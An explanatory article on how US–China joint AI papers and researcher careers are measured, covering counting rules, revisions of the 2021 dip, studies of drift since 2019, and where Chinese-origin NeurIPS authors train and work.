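# US–China collaboration in AI research: what data on joint papers and researcher careers show

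## How joint papers and researcher careers are counted

Scientists in the United States and China have written papers together for decades, and many Chinese-born researchers have trained or worked at American institutions. The two countries are also each other's main rivals in artificial intelligence, and people disagree about whether their researchers should keep working together. Those who favour restrictions fear that joint work gives China knowledge of military or commercial value. The US Justice Department acted on that fear through the China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022 and mainly prosecuted academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties on grant applications. Those who favour openness warn that separation would do harm. Kitajima and Okamura (2023), in *Evolving landscape of US-China science collaboration*, argue that isolated research blocs would be worse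 at handling shared problems such as pandemics. Analysts at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank that takes the security concerns seriously, add in *US and Chinese tech research is decoupling* that democracies could lose the ability to steer how technology develops.

Much of this argument rests on counts of papers with authors in both countries and records of where AI researchers studied and now work. The rules used to compile this data can change the answer and sometimes reverse it.

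### From an address to a country

A joint paper is one with at least one author at a US institution and at least one at a Chinese institution, whatever the authors' nationality. Many of the available AI figures come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. ETO uses the Merged Academic Corpus, a collection of more than 280 million scholarly articles. ETO's *Documentation* for the corpus describes how the articles are processed. Software first merges duplicates, so that a preprint and its later conference version become one article, dated to the earlier year. It then reads the affiliation beside each author's name, matches it to an organisation and looks up that organisation's country in a public registry. For organisations outside the registry, ETO's own model supplies the country. After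 this process, 28% of the distinct organisations still have no country assigned, and 21% of the articles have no author data.

A paper counts for a country based only on the address printed on it. In an example from ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, Professor Jane Smith's papers from the University of Texas count for the United States even after she moves to Tokyo, and her Tokyo papers count for Japan even if she grew up in Chicago. By the same rule, a paper by two Chinese citizens, one at Stanford and one at Tsinghua, counts as a US–China joint paper. A paper by a Chinese citizen and an American who both work at MIT counts only for the United States.

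A paper can count for several pairs of countries at once. ETO's *Documentation* for its cross-border data gives the example of a paper from New York University, Oxford and Peking University, which counts once each for US–UK, US–China and China–UK. A second American university on the paper would not change these counts. ETO leaves out any year in which a pair has fewer than 25 joint papers, because errors in the address data could heavily distort so small a count. For the United States and China, that rule can matter only in narrow subfields.

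ETO identifies AI papers with language models trained on titles and abstracts from arXiv, the open repository where much AI work first appears. Authors choose subject tags for the preprints they post there, and arXiv's editors correct the tags. ETO ran the trained models over every other article since 2010 that has an English title or abstract, so a paper counts as AI if it resembles what arXiv authors label as AI. The boundary of a subject is unclear, especially when the subject is young. When CSET researchers labelled 256 papers a second time for relevance to AI safety, the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time. A paper with only a Chinese title and abstract cannot get the AI tag. An earlier CSET method reduced this gap by adding papers that matched a list of English and Chinese key phrases, so it is risky to combine figures from different versions into one trend line.

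Sources differ on whether to count Hong Kong as part of China. Hong Kong has its own code in the international standard list of countries and territories, and ETO calls any place with such a code a "country", so Hong Kong may appear separately from China. The blogger jmsallan, in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, used the same codes for papers from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, and one paper was listed under China, Hong Kong and the United States. Under that coding, a paper by authors at Stanford and the University of Hong Kong is not a US–China paper. The Nature Index, a database run by the publisher Springer Nature, instead lists *The University of Hong Kong (HKU)* under China. Hong Kong produces enough papers for this choice to matter. Among the 50 institutions with the most papers at ICLR in 2026, mainland China had about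 44% of the total and Hong Kong another 7.7%, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*.

If an author has both an American and a Chinese employer, the paper counts as a joint paper even when that person wrote it alone. Such cases are common enough to affect the counts. *The Rise of Multiple Institutional Affiliations in Academia* (2019) found that China was the leading host country for the foreign affiliations of US-based researchers in 2016–2019. Some of these posts are honorary and involve little work on site. If American universities discourage second appointments in China, the number of joint papers can therefore fall even if no collaboration has ended.

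### Whole and fractional counting

Whole counting gives each country on a paper full credit, while fractional counting divides one credit among the countries in proportion to their authors. The US National Science Board's *Discovery* (2025), part of a regular report to the President and Congress, uses fractional counts to measure each country's output, since they avoid counting the same paper twice, and whole counts to measure collaboration, since each paper is one instance of working together. The Board cautions that the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable.

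The counting method can greatly change the gap between the two countries, as an analysis of ICLR 2026 shows. When the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy gave every institution full credit for each paper it appeared on, mainland China led the United States by about 44% to 32%. When he split each paper's credit among its institutions, the two countries were nearly equal, at 28.1% for China and 28.3% for the United States. Part of the difference may arise because the first pair of figures covers only the top 50 institutions. But giving full credit also favours whichever country has more institutions on each paper, since three Beijing universities on one paper earn China three credits.

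The Nature Index publishes both a whole count, called Count, and a fractional count, called Share. For a paper by three US-based authors and one China-based author, each country gets a Count of 1. The United States gets a Share of 0.75 and China a Share of 0.25, on the assumption that all four authors contributed equally. According to Springer Nature's press release *Chinese institutions on the rise, but the United States holds its position* (2022), the index splits an author's portion equally if she has two affiliations. If the China-based author also listed an American university, the Shares would become 0.875 and 0.125. An overseas laboratory counts toward its host country, so an American company's laboratory in Beijing adds to China's total.

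Dividing a country's Share by its Count gives a rough measure of how much it works with foreign researchers. A paper with only domestic authors adds 1 to both, so a country with no foreign co-authors would have a ratio of 100%. A paper with foreign co-authors still adds 1 to Count but less than 1 to Share. Suppose Chinese institutions published ten papers, nine with only domestic authors and the tenth the four-author paper above. Their Count is 10, their Share is 9.25 and the ratio is 92.5%. Nature Index's *Frequently asked questions* advises readers to interpret a ratio near 100% as meaning that foreign authors contributed little to the country's papers.

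The ratio groups all foreign partners together, so it cannot show whether a country is collaborating less with the United States in particular or with all countries. It also depends on team size. If the tenth paper had 19 China-based authors and one American, the ratio would be 99.5%, although one paper in ten was still international.

### Why the Nature Index misses much AI research

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. The best known is the annual Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS). In 2025 it accepted more than 5,200 papers, 24.5% of those submitted, according to IntuitionLabs' *NeurIPS 2025 a guide to key papers trends stats*.

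Until June 2026, the Nature Index covered 145 journals in the natural and health sciences and no AI conferences. *Nature Index expands to applied and social sciences* (2026), the press release for that month's overhaul, gives the new coverage as 177 journals and one conference. The conference is very probably IROS, a robotics meeting, because it was the only one on the list that Nature Index (2025) proposed the previous December, which left out NeurIPS and ICLR. The Index's figures on US–China ties therefore cover elite science in general, including AI applied to chemistry or medicine, and are of little use for measuring ties in machine learning as a field. Springer Nature added the new titles' articles only back to 2024, so comparing later figures with those for 2023 mixes two different sets of publications.

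### When the count rises and the intensity falls

Collaboration intensity is the number of joint papers divided by the average of the two countries' total papers. Unlike a raw count of joint papers, it adjusts for how much each country publishes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| US papers | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Chinese papers | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Joint papers | 100 | 120 |
| Joint papers as a share of US papers | 10% | 10% |
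| Joint papers as a share of Chinese papers | 10% | 6% |
| Collaboration intensity | 10% | 7.5% |

In the second year the average output is (1,200 + 2,000) ÷ 2 = 1,600 papers, so the intensity is 120 ÷ 1,600, or 7.5%. Keeping it at 10% would have required 160 joint papers. It would be correct to report that the number of joint papers grew by 20%, that the intensity of collaboration fell by a quarter, or that the share of American papers written with Chinese researchers stayed the same.

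ASPI's analysts prefer intensity because growth in total research can hide a fall in collaboration per unit of research. That is a fair reason to use it when measuring how closely two research systems are connected. In the example, however, intensity fell because China's output doubled while joint work grew more slowly, and nobody ended a partnership. Researchers cutting ties could have produced the same fall, so a drop in intensity alone is weak evidence that any policy drove researchers apart.

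Studies also build the measure differently. ASPI divides joint papers by the geometric average of the two countries' totals (the square root of their product), which keeps the larger country from dominating. In the invented example, that average is about 1,549 papers in year 2, and the intensity is 7.7%. ASPI also weights each paper by its authors, so a paper by one American and one Australian counts for more than the same paper with three Germans added. Kitajima and Okamura instead divide joint papers by all papers with an author in either country, then subtract this overlap from 1 to get a "distance". In the example, the overlap falls from 5.3% (100 of 1,900 papers) to 3.9% (120 of 3,080). All these versions move in the same direction here, but their levels differ enough that figures from different studies should not be compared directly.

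### How career studies infer origins and moves

Career studies follow people instead of papers. The best known come from MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago. MacroPolo used researchers with papers accepted at NeurIPS to represent roughly the top 20% of AI researchers, and traced where they had studied and where they worked. It recorded the country of each researcher's undergraduate degree as their "country of origin", a stand-in for nationality, which public records seldom give. Someone with a first degree from Tsinghua, a doctorate from Berkeley and a job in California therefore counts as a researcher of Chinese origin who went to the United States and stayed.

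The country of a researcher's first degree is a reasonable proxy for origin as long as most people take that degree at home. It fails for those who leave earlier. For example, a student from Chengdu who enters the University of Michigan at eighteen is counted as having an American origin. The degree also doesn't show a person's current citizenship.

A second method uses publication records instead of CVs. Kitajima and Okamura used OpenAlex, a free database of publications, to compare the affiliations each researcher listed from one year to the next. If a researcher lists addresses in both countries one year and only a Chinese address the next, they record a flow of knowledge from the United States to China. They do not call this migration, since the person may have lived in Shanghai throughout and given up a second post. The method covers far more people than any search through CVs, but provides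 less information about each. It cannot distinguish a Chinese scientist going home from an American taking a first job in Beijing. Anyone who joins a company and stops publishing disappears from the data, and the databases sometimes split one author's papers between two spellings of a name.

### What publications miss

The largest known gap is in Chinese-language work, because many papers appear only in China-based journals that ETO's sources do not include. Earlier versions of the corpus covered these journals better, but ETO and many other organisations outside China have since lost access to them. Scopus, the commercial database behind the National Science Board's figures, requires an English title and abstract, and the Board acknowledges that this understates China's output.

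Leaving out Chinese-language journals probably makes China look more connected than it is. Papers in these journals probably have few American co-authors, so omitting them lowers China's total far more than it lowers the number of joint papers. If the invented example had missed 400 such papers in year 2, the true intensity would be 6.7%, not 7.5%.

Counts for recent years can be too low because databases take time to add new papers. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be materially incomplete. A drop at the end of a chart may only mean that some papers have not been added yet.

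Company and military research may never become public, and ETO cannot know how much of it there is. This is a serious omission in AI, because companies build the most advanced systems and have commercial reasons to keep their methods secret. Chinese and American engineers can spend years on the same model in a California laboratory without their work appearing in any count of papers.

Informal exchange leaves even less of a record. Researchers read each other's preprints, reuse code, talk at conferences and keep in touch with former supervisors. Xie and Freeman (2023), in *Creating and Connecting US and China Science*, give a sense of how common such links may be. They estimated that, across all fields of science in 2018, China-born researchers working in the United States contributed to 27% of papers with a US address, and China-born researchers who had returned home after gaining research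 experience in the United States contributed to 38% of papers with a Chinese address. Both groups of papers far outnumbered joint papers. The usual measure of collaboration does not count the work of a returned scientist who publishes only with colleagues in China.

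## US–China joint AI papers since 2019

As of March 2022, the number of joint AI papers by US and Chinese institutions seemed to have fallen for the first time in more than a decade, from more than 10,000 in 2020 to about 9,660 in 2021. The South China Morning Post reported these figures in *US-China collaboration in AI papers drops amid ongoing tech war*, citing the AI Index, an annual report by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Tech Monitor named the China Initiative, which had ended in February 2022, as a likely cause.

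In Stanford HAI's *China and the United States* (2022), Raymond Perrault, who co-chaired the Index's steering committee, said it was unclear whether the dip in US–China joint papers came from a lag in the data, a temporary disruption or a more fundamental change. Joint papers between most other countries, including the United States and Canada, had also dipped slightly. That was a reason to suspect the data, since prosecutions over ties to China were unlikely to have reduced US collaboration with Canada.

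### How the fall of 2021 became a rise

A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* no longer showed a fall. It reported 10,470 joint papers for 2021, 2.1% more than in 2020. ETO's Country Activity Tracker, an online tool that follows AI research by country, also showed a rise, of about 3%. CSET runs ETO and had supplied the data for both editions of the Index, so the conflicting figures came from earlier and later versions of much the same data.

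Stanford HAI said that the 2022 edition counted 2021's papers before the databases had added them all, and that CSET began including Chinese-language papers for the 2023 edition.

The revisions suggest that late records mattered more than the addition of Chinese-language papers. New Chinese-language papers should have raised the 2020 and 2021 figures by similar proportions, while late records mostly raise the latest year. Between editions, the 2021 figure grew by 8.4% and the 2020 figure by at most 2.5%. The later edition's 2020 figure is about 10,250 joint papers, calculated from the 2.1% rise to 10,470 in 2021.

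The revised data still show that growth slowed markedly. The number of joint papers roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021, and the smallest yearly growth in that period was 2.1%.

ETO last updated the *Country Activity Tracker* in December 2025. The National's *Chart of the week* (2025) gives a newer total from ETO's data of more than 46,000 joint AI papers over the previous decade, more than any other pair of countries. That averages about 4,600 a year, less than half the AI Index's figure for 2021 alone. ETO almost certainly used a narrower set of papers, since the Index's figures for 2019–2021 add up to roughly 30,000 and a collapse in collaboration therefore cannot explain the gap. Definitions of AI vary widely. CSET counted nearly 500,000 AI publications worldwide in 2021, while *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) reports 60,000 for 2024 from the Dimensions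 database. A ten-year total also cannot show whether joint papers have risen or fallen since 2021.

### A peak in 2019, or only a weaker tie?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) cover the later years. They analysed 1.4 million AI publications from Web of Science, a commercial database, and divided 2000–2025 into four phases:

- 2000–2009: a network led by Western countries
- 2010–2016: China's rise, with two centres emerging
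- 2017–2021: peak collaboration amid political strain
- 2022–2025: "strategic bifurcation", as the network splits

Marina Zhang, the lead author, told The Wire China that the US–China partnership in AI peaked in 2019 and that joint papers' share of the total has since declined. If she meant that the share peaked in 2019, her account is compatible with CSET's revised data, in which the number of joint papers kept rising until 2021 but the field grew faster. If she meant that the number peaked, the two databases conflict, perhaps because CSET's collection included preprints and Chinese sources as well as Web of Science. The four phases describe when the network changed, but they cannot establish that politics caused the changes.

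Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, estimated how many joint papers the US and China would have written if countries chose their partners at random. They used 1,992,760 AI papers from OpenAlex, published between 1990 and 2021. They avoided simple counts because a small number of joint papers can be a large share of a country's international work. In 2021, France wrote 198 papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but the 52 made up almost 15% of Tunisia's international papers, while the 198 made up about 5% of Italy's.

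Their comparison, known as a null model, works as follows:

1. For each year, they built a network in which a link between two countries carries the number of papers the two wrote together.
2. They recorded how many partner countries each country had, and how many international joint papers it had in total.
3. They generated 500 random networks for that year. Each country kept its number of partners and its total of joint papers, on average, but the model randomised which countries worked together and how much. The probability that countries i and j share w papers, relative to the probability that they share none, is xᵢxⱼ(yᵢyⱼ)ʷ. The x and y values are numbers fitted to each country's real totals.
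4. They averaged the US–China link over the 500 networks to get an expected number of joint papers, and then calculated a z-score:

z = (actual number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation across the random networks

A z-score of 0 means that two countries work together as much as expected by chance, and a negative score means they work together less. Suppose two countries write 4,000 joint papers in a year when the model's prediction is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 5,000. Their score is −0.2. Ten years later they write 6,000, but the prediction is 12,000, with a standard deviation of 12,000. Their score has fallen to −0.5 even though they write 50% more joint papers.

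Since 2008, researchers in the United States and China have written more AI papers together than those in any other pair of countries. The number of joint papers has grown steadily since the 1990s, but the number the model predicted was larger and grew faster. Gallo and colleagues found the same for citations between the two countries, which have increased but fallen further below the model's prediction.

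The standard deviations in the example are large because of the formula in step 3. For two big countries, the standard deviation is about equal to the expected number, so even a complete end to joint work would score only about −1. The direction of the score therefore means more than its size. Gallo and colleagues also tested two alternatives with less random spread. One statistically removed the variation in countries' totals between random networks. The other repeatedly swapped partners, turning links A–B and C–D into A–D and C–B, which preserves every country's total exactly. The United States and China drifted apart under both. The result for other countries was less robust. France, Israel and the Netherlands grew closer to both powers in the main model, but no country did so under the swapping method.

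The model improves on collaboration intensity by using only international papers, so a boom in papers by purely Chinese teams cannot directly weaken the US–China score. But the drift began in the 2000s, long before the China Initiative, and most of the largest AI producers have drifted apart from one another, including the leading countries within Europe. Some of the US–China drift may therefore result from big research countries gaining many new, smaller partners. The data also end in 2021, so they cover little of the period after 2019.

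### Joint papers at leading conferences

WIRED magazine counted 134 US–China joint papers among 4,497 papers at NeurIPS in 2024, and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The number rose while the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%, but neither change is strong evidence of a trend. WIRED used an AI tool to extract the affiliations, and eight wrongly included papers in 2025 would turn the rise into a fall. Chance could easily produce a difference in shares this small. The counts are more useful for estimating how common joint papers are, which was about one NeurIPS paper in 35 across the two years.

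Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, examined 106,622 papers from 13 top AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that the international share of machine-learning papers had recently declined, and linked this to strained US–China relations. Part of their evidence is the AI Index's 2.1% growth figure for 2021, which cannot show that joint work contracted because it is still an increase, though a slower one.

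### Science and technology as a whole

The evidence of a fall is stronger outside AI. Japanese government analysts, whose work ETO discussed, found that US–China joint papers in all sciences fell by 5% in 2021, while international papers overall rose by 7%. *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)* (2022) also shows that joint papers rose until 2019 and fell in 2020 and 2021.

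ASPI found that the weighted number of joint US–China papers across 74 critical technologies, a group that extends far beyond AI, began to fall after 2019. Collaboration intensity also drifted back towards its 2005 level. US scientists were involved in nearly half of China's international collaborations in these technologies in 2016, compared with slightly more than a quarter now, although the United States remains China's largest partner.

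Scientific American's *China-U.S. Science Collaborations Are Declining, Slowing Key Research* describes a similar decline across all sciences, found by a team at Springer Nature in China. Papers with foreign co-authors made up 26.6% of China's output in 2018, or about 110,000 articles, and their share had dropped by 7.2 percentage points by 2023. Most of the drop came from collaboration with the US, as the share of papers with US co-authors fell by 6.4 points from its 2017 peak. China's total output nearly doubled between 2018 and 2023, to 759,000 articles. Applying the lower share to that total gives about 147,000 international papers in 2023, up from 110,000 in 2018.

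| Source | Database | Papers and years | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2022 edition | CSET | AI, 2010–2021 | Number | Fall in 2021 |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 edition | CSET, revised | AI, 2010–2021 | Number | Up 2.1% in 2021 |
| ETO | Country Activity Tracker | AI, 2020–2021 | Number | Up about 3% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Web of Science | AI, 2000–2025 | Network links, share | Peak in 2019 |
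| Gallo and colleagues | OpenAlex | AI, 1990–2021 | Number against random expectation | Number up, score down |
| WIRED | NeurIPS papers | AI, 2024–2025 | Number and share | 134 to 141; 3.0% to 2.7% |
| ASPI | Web of Science | 74 technologies, 2005–2024 | Weighted number, intensity | Both down since 2019 |
| Scientific American | InCites (Web of Science) | All sciences, 2013–2023 | Share of China's papers | US share down since 2017 |

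There is good evidence that US–China joint AI papers have grown more slowly than the field, but little evidence that their number has fallen. The decline in joint papers across technology as a whole did not extend to AI, at least in 2021, when joint AI papers increased.

### What could explain the change

Some of the fall in shares comes from the growth of China's own output. Ellis reports that by 2024 China published as many AI papers as the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union combined. NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency, found that only 17% of China's AI papers in 2017–2022 had international co-authors, compared with 37% of American ones.

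Growth in China's domestic research cannot fully explain the falling US share, because it should reduce every foreign partner's share alike. Between 2016 and 2021, papers with Americans fell from 12% to 8% of all China's papers, while papers with the European Union held their share, according to *Changes in co-publication patterns among China, the European Union (28)*. ASPI also found that the US share of China's international work fell from nearly half to about a quarter, and domestic growth does not affect that figure because it excludes purely Chinese papers. Either US–China work met obstacles of its own or China's work with other countries grew much faster, and probably both happened. ASPI found that China's ties with Pakistan and Saudi Arabia strengthened considerably.

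The same comparison is evidence against the pandemic as the main cause. Travel restrictions should also have reduced China's collaboration with Europe and US collaboration with all countries. John Haupt of the University of Arizona told Times Higher Education that US–China papers fell in 2021, with no similar fall in either country's papers with its other top partners. His data for that year were incomplete, but a general delay in indexing should have lowered the counts for those partners too. The decline in the US share of China's papers also began before the pandemic and continued until at least 2023. This fits Zhang's statement to Scientific American that the pandemic made an existing decline worse.

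In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to rely less on counts of papers in international journals. This may have made foreign co-authors less valuable to Chinese researchers. But the change came after the 2019 turning point, and it does not explain well a shift away from Americans in particular.

The China Initiative specifically targeted ties between the US and China. ASPI notes that the 2019 downturn coincided with it and concludes that policies of this kind are having an effect. But the downturn came almost too soon to be an effect of the programme. A researcher who ended a partnership in spring 2019, a few months after the programme began, might still have had joint papers appearing in 2020. The US share of China's papers had also started to fall after 2017, before any prosecutions under the Initiative. The programme may therefore have sped up the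 decline, but it could not have started it.

The best causal evidence comes from the life sciences. *The impact of US-China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) studied the effects of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, into scientists' foreign ties. It compared US scientists who had collaborators in China with those who had collaborators elsewhere. Scientific American reports that those with Chinese collaborators were less productive during the investigations.

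This comparison is much stronger evidence than a change in a trend around the date of a policy. Both groups worked internationally and lived through the pandemic, so neither international work nor the pandemic alone can explain the difference between them. However, China kept its borders closed longer than most countries, which may have done extra harm to scientists working with Chinese laboratories. The study also measured scientists' overall productivity, not their number of joint papers. Its results make it credible that investigations damaged research involving China, but they can't be used to estimate how many joint AI papers were lost, especially as many AI researchers have no NIH funding.

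Within AI, most of the evidence is personal testimony. Mengye Ren, a computer scientist at New York University, told The Wire China that "the chilling effect is real" and that people worry about even giving talks at Chinese universities. He said he had seen "very few, if any" US–China collaborations. WIRED counted 141 at NeurIPS in 2025, a conference for which Ren was communications chair, so his impression cannot hold for the whole field. His account is better evidence of fear among researchers than of how often they collaborate. He spoke about four years after the Initiative ended, so its closure evidently did not restore confidence.

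US-based scientists also blamed visa restrictions. One professor at a leading public university told The Wire China that he now struggles to find applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University. Many collaborations grow out of ties that Chinese researchers formed while training in America, as Stanford HAI observed, so fewer students today may lead to fewer joint papers several years from now. Visa policy is therefore a weak explanation for a turn in 2019 but a more plausible one for low growth in the late 2020s.

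Finally, some of the decline may come from researchers changing the affiliations they list. Scientific American reports that the number of researchers in Scopus, across all fields, who listed both US and Chinese affiliations fell by more than 20% between 2019 and 2021. The China Initiative gave them a strong reason to drop a second post, since many of its cases concerned undisclosed Chinese ties. Dropping a post can lower the count of joint papers without ending any collaboration, but only where a paper had no other author in China. The 20% figure counts people, not papers, so it does not measure how much of the fall in joint papers came from changed affiliations.

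## Where leading AI researchers train and work

Career studies include Chinese-origin researchers who work in American laboratories and publish only with colleagues there, whom counts of joint papers miss. Studies of the NeurIPS conference show that Chinese institutions overtook American ones as employers of its authors between 2019 and 2025. But two researchers traced the Chinese-origin authors who worked for American institutions in 2019 and found that nearly all were still there.

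### How MacroPolo built its sample

MacroPolo's Global AI Talent Tracker records the first degree, graduate school and employer of each sampled NeurIPS author, using the first degree as a proxy for origin. The first edition, which MacroPolo published with *America's Got AI Talent* (2020), covered 675 authors from the 2019 conference. The second, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), covered the 2022 conference.

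MacroPolo calls these authors the top 20% of AI researchers because NeurIPS accepts roughly that share of the papers it receives (21.6% in 2019 and 25.6% in 2022). But the acceptance rate covers only papers submitted to one conference, so it doesn't measure how their authors compare with other AI researchers. The "top 20%" includes a student who is fifth author on a single accepted paper but leaves out a senior engineer who publishes nothing.

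The figures also depend on how employers are assigned to countries. An earlier MacroPolo study, *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), used the location of the employer's headquarters, so a researcher at Microsoft's Beijing laboratory counted as working for an American institution. It counted Hong Kong institutions as Chinese. The Tracker's 2020 edition also used headquarters to define US institutions, so "working in the US" only loosely describes its best-known figure, which includes people at American companies abroad. MacroPolo's *Regional Dives* suggests that there are many such people in Europe, where most top-tier researchers outside universities work for American companies such as Google. For the share of Chinese-origin researchers still in China, MacroPolo used physical location instead.

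Some of the samples are very small. In the 2019 study, MacroPolo estimated that 78% of Chinese-origin researchers with American graduate degrees (11 of 14) had stayed at US institutions, with a margin of error of 22 percentage points. The figure in the 2020 edition was 88%, but the difference is not evidence that more people were staying.

### From 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo has since closed, but The Economist repeated its method in March 2026 in *China's lead in the battle for AI talent*, using a random sample of 600 papers from NeurIPS 2025 with almost 4,000 authors. The table combines both sets of results. All the percentages describe the broad group, the supposed top 20%.

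| | NeurIPS 2019 | NeurIPS 2022 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 1,428 | 2,671 | 5,290 |
| Authors of Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 51% |
| Authors of American origin | 20% | 18% | 12% |
| Authors at US institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |
| Authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| Chinese-origin authors located in China | 34% | 58% | 68% |
| Chinese-origin share of authors at US institutions | 27% | 38% | 35% |

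City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* also gives several of the 2025 figures, including the 37%. MacroPolo did not publish the share of Chinese-origin authors who were in China in 2022, so the 58% comes from The Economist. The 58% is consistent with the other numbers, because if everyone at a Chinese institution in 2022 had been of Chinese origin, 28 of every 47 Chinese-origin authors, or 60%, would have worked at one.

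China's five-point lead as an employer in 2025 is less certain than a sample of 4,000 people suggests. The margin of error on the lead would be under three points if the authors had been sampled independently, but co-authors often work in the same country. In the extreme case, where each paper's authors all worked in one country, the sample would hold only 600 independent observations and the margin would be nearly seven points. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the AI research mapping project AI World, covers every accepted paper rather than a sample. The Wire China reports that China overtook the United States in papers presented that year, based on AI World's data.

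The percentages also don't account for the conference's growth. NeurIPS accepted 3.7 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2019. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number at US institutions roughly doubled, even as their share fell from 59% to 32%, and the number at Chinese institutions grew about twelvefold. By the same calculation, US institutions had more than twice as many Chinese-origin authors in 2025 as in 2019. That number almost certainly grew, but far more slowly than the number of authors at Chinese institutions.

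The United States still depends heavily on these researchers. In 2020 MacroPolo calculated that the country would lose 29% of its top-tier researchers and two-thirds of its lead over China if all Chinese-origin researchers had to leave. The calculation gives an upper limit on China's gain because it assumes that everyone would go back to China, when some would surely go to Canada, Britain or Singapore instead.

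### The smaller elite

MacroPolo also reported on the top 2% of AI researchers. In 2019, 35% of them were American by origin and 10% Chinese, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington. By 2022 the shares were 28% and 26%, according to MIT Technology Review's *Four things you need to know about China’s AI talent pool* (2024). China had nearly caught up with the United States as a place where these researchers took their first degrees, but MacroPolo found that far more of them still worked in the United States than in any other country.

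The two groups are easy to mix up. MIT Technology Review also reports that the share of "elite" researchers working in the United States fell from about three-fifths to two-fifths. These figures match the 59% and 42% in the table, which are for the top 20% of researchers.

The United States also leads at the very top in more recent data. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) compares ordinary papers at ICLR 2026 with the 4% that the organisers chose for oral presentation. Chinese institutions had about 40% of author affiliations on the ordinary papers and American institutions about 30%. On the oral papers, the shares were reversed. AI World had found a similar pattern at NeurIPS 2025. Which country leads therefore depends on how selective the measure is. But China's position has improved greatly even by the strictest measure. At NeurIPS in 2018, MacroPolo found that only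 ten of the 113 researchers with oral papers were Chinese-born, and all ten either worked at US institutions or were about to join one.

### Why most stayed while the balance shifted

Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang tested whether the rise from 34% to 68% reflected a wave of Chinese scientists leaving America in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The 675 authors covered by the first Talent Tracker, which Sheehan co-wrote, included 100 of Chinese origin who were at US institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 of them were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were in other countries. If the 100 are a fair sample of such researchers, the true share who stayed is probably between 79% and 92%.

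The Carnegie study follows one group of people over time, while the NeurIPS figures compare different groups, and most people in the 2025 group were probably not in the 2019 sample. A rough calculation shows that returning scientists could have contributed little to the rise in the share of Chinese-origin authors in China, from 34% in 2019 to 68% in 2025. In 2019, 56% of Chinese-origin authors were in the United States. If a tenth of them had moved to China, China's share would have risen to about 40%. If every Chinese-origin author in a third country had also moved there, it would have reached about 50%. The rest of the rise must have come from newer authors.

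Many of those newer authors never left China. In its 2019 study, MacroPolo estimated that about 35% of Chinese-born NeurIPS authors had attended graduate school in China and nearly 60% in the United States. By 2025, around three-fifths were continuing their studies in China, City AM reports. Researchers tend to stay where they finish their training. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 90% of those who attended graduate school in China stayed there to work, as did 80% of those who attended in the United States, according to MIT Technology Review.

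The flow of AI researchers into the United States has fallen 89% since 2017, according to a Stanford report cited by Fortune (2026), although more still enter than leave. That figure covers all nationalities, so it doesn't show how much of the fall involves China. Not every Chinese student who stays away does so by choice. The Economist reports that in 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to institutions in China.

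China's new undergraduate AI programmes can explain little of the rise in the share of Chinese-origin authors from 29% in 2019 to 47% in 2022, although the expansion of AI teaching is a common explanation for it. China has added more than 2,000 of these programmes since 2018, according to WRAL TechWire's *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S*, but students who entered the first ones in 2018 would have graduated only in 2022. Older computer science departments must have trained most of these authors.

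Returns have probably increased as well, though from a low level. Among Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, The Economist found that 12% were back in China in 2019 and 28% in 2025. The 28% is consistent with the ten in 100 that Sheehan and Zhuang found, because it covers degrees from every foreign country and includes people who graduated after 2019, who may have been readier to leave than researchers with established American careers. It also covers only people who still publish at NeurIPS. In the Carnegie study, 41 of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States work for companies. Any whose employer keeps its research secret would drop out of The Economist's sample, while someone who returned to a Chinese university would probably remain in it.

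The 68% may also overstate the share who stay for good. Nearly half of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30% in the West, according to figures from the data firm Digital Science cited by City AM and The Economist. A master's student in Beijing counts as having stayed in China, even if she starts a doctorate at Stanford the following year.

A small number of returns can still matter a great deal, which a retention rate doesn't show because it counts every researcher equally. One of the ten who went back, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Of the others, one founded a company, two took leading roles at large technology firms and five became professors at top Chinese universities.

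### The researchers behind DeepSeek

Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution (2026) examined the careers of all 356 researchers named on seven main papers from DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised its rivals in January 2025. The latest of these papers, from April 2026, covers the V4 model. They could establish past affiliations for 271 of the researchers, of whom 145 (53.5%) had worked and studied only at Chinese institutions. Because the histories of the other 85 are unknown, the share among all 356 could be anywhere from 41% to 65%.

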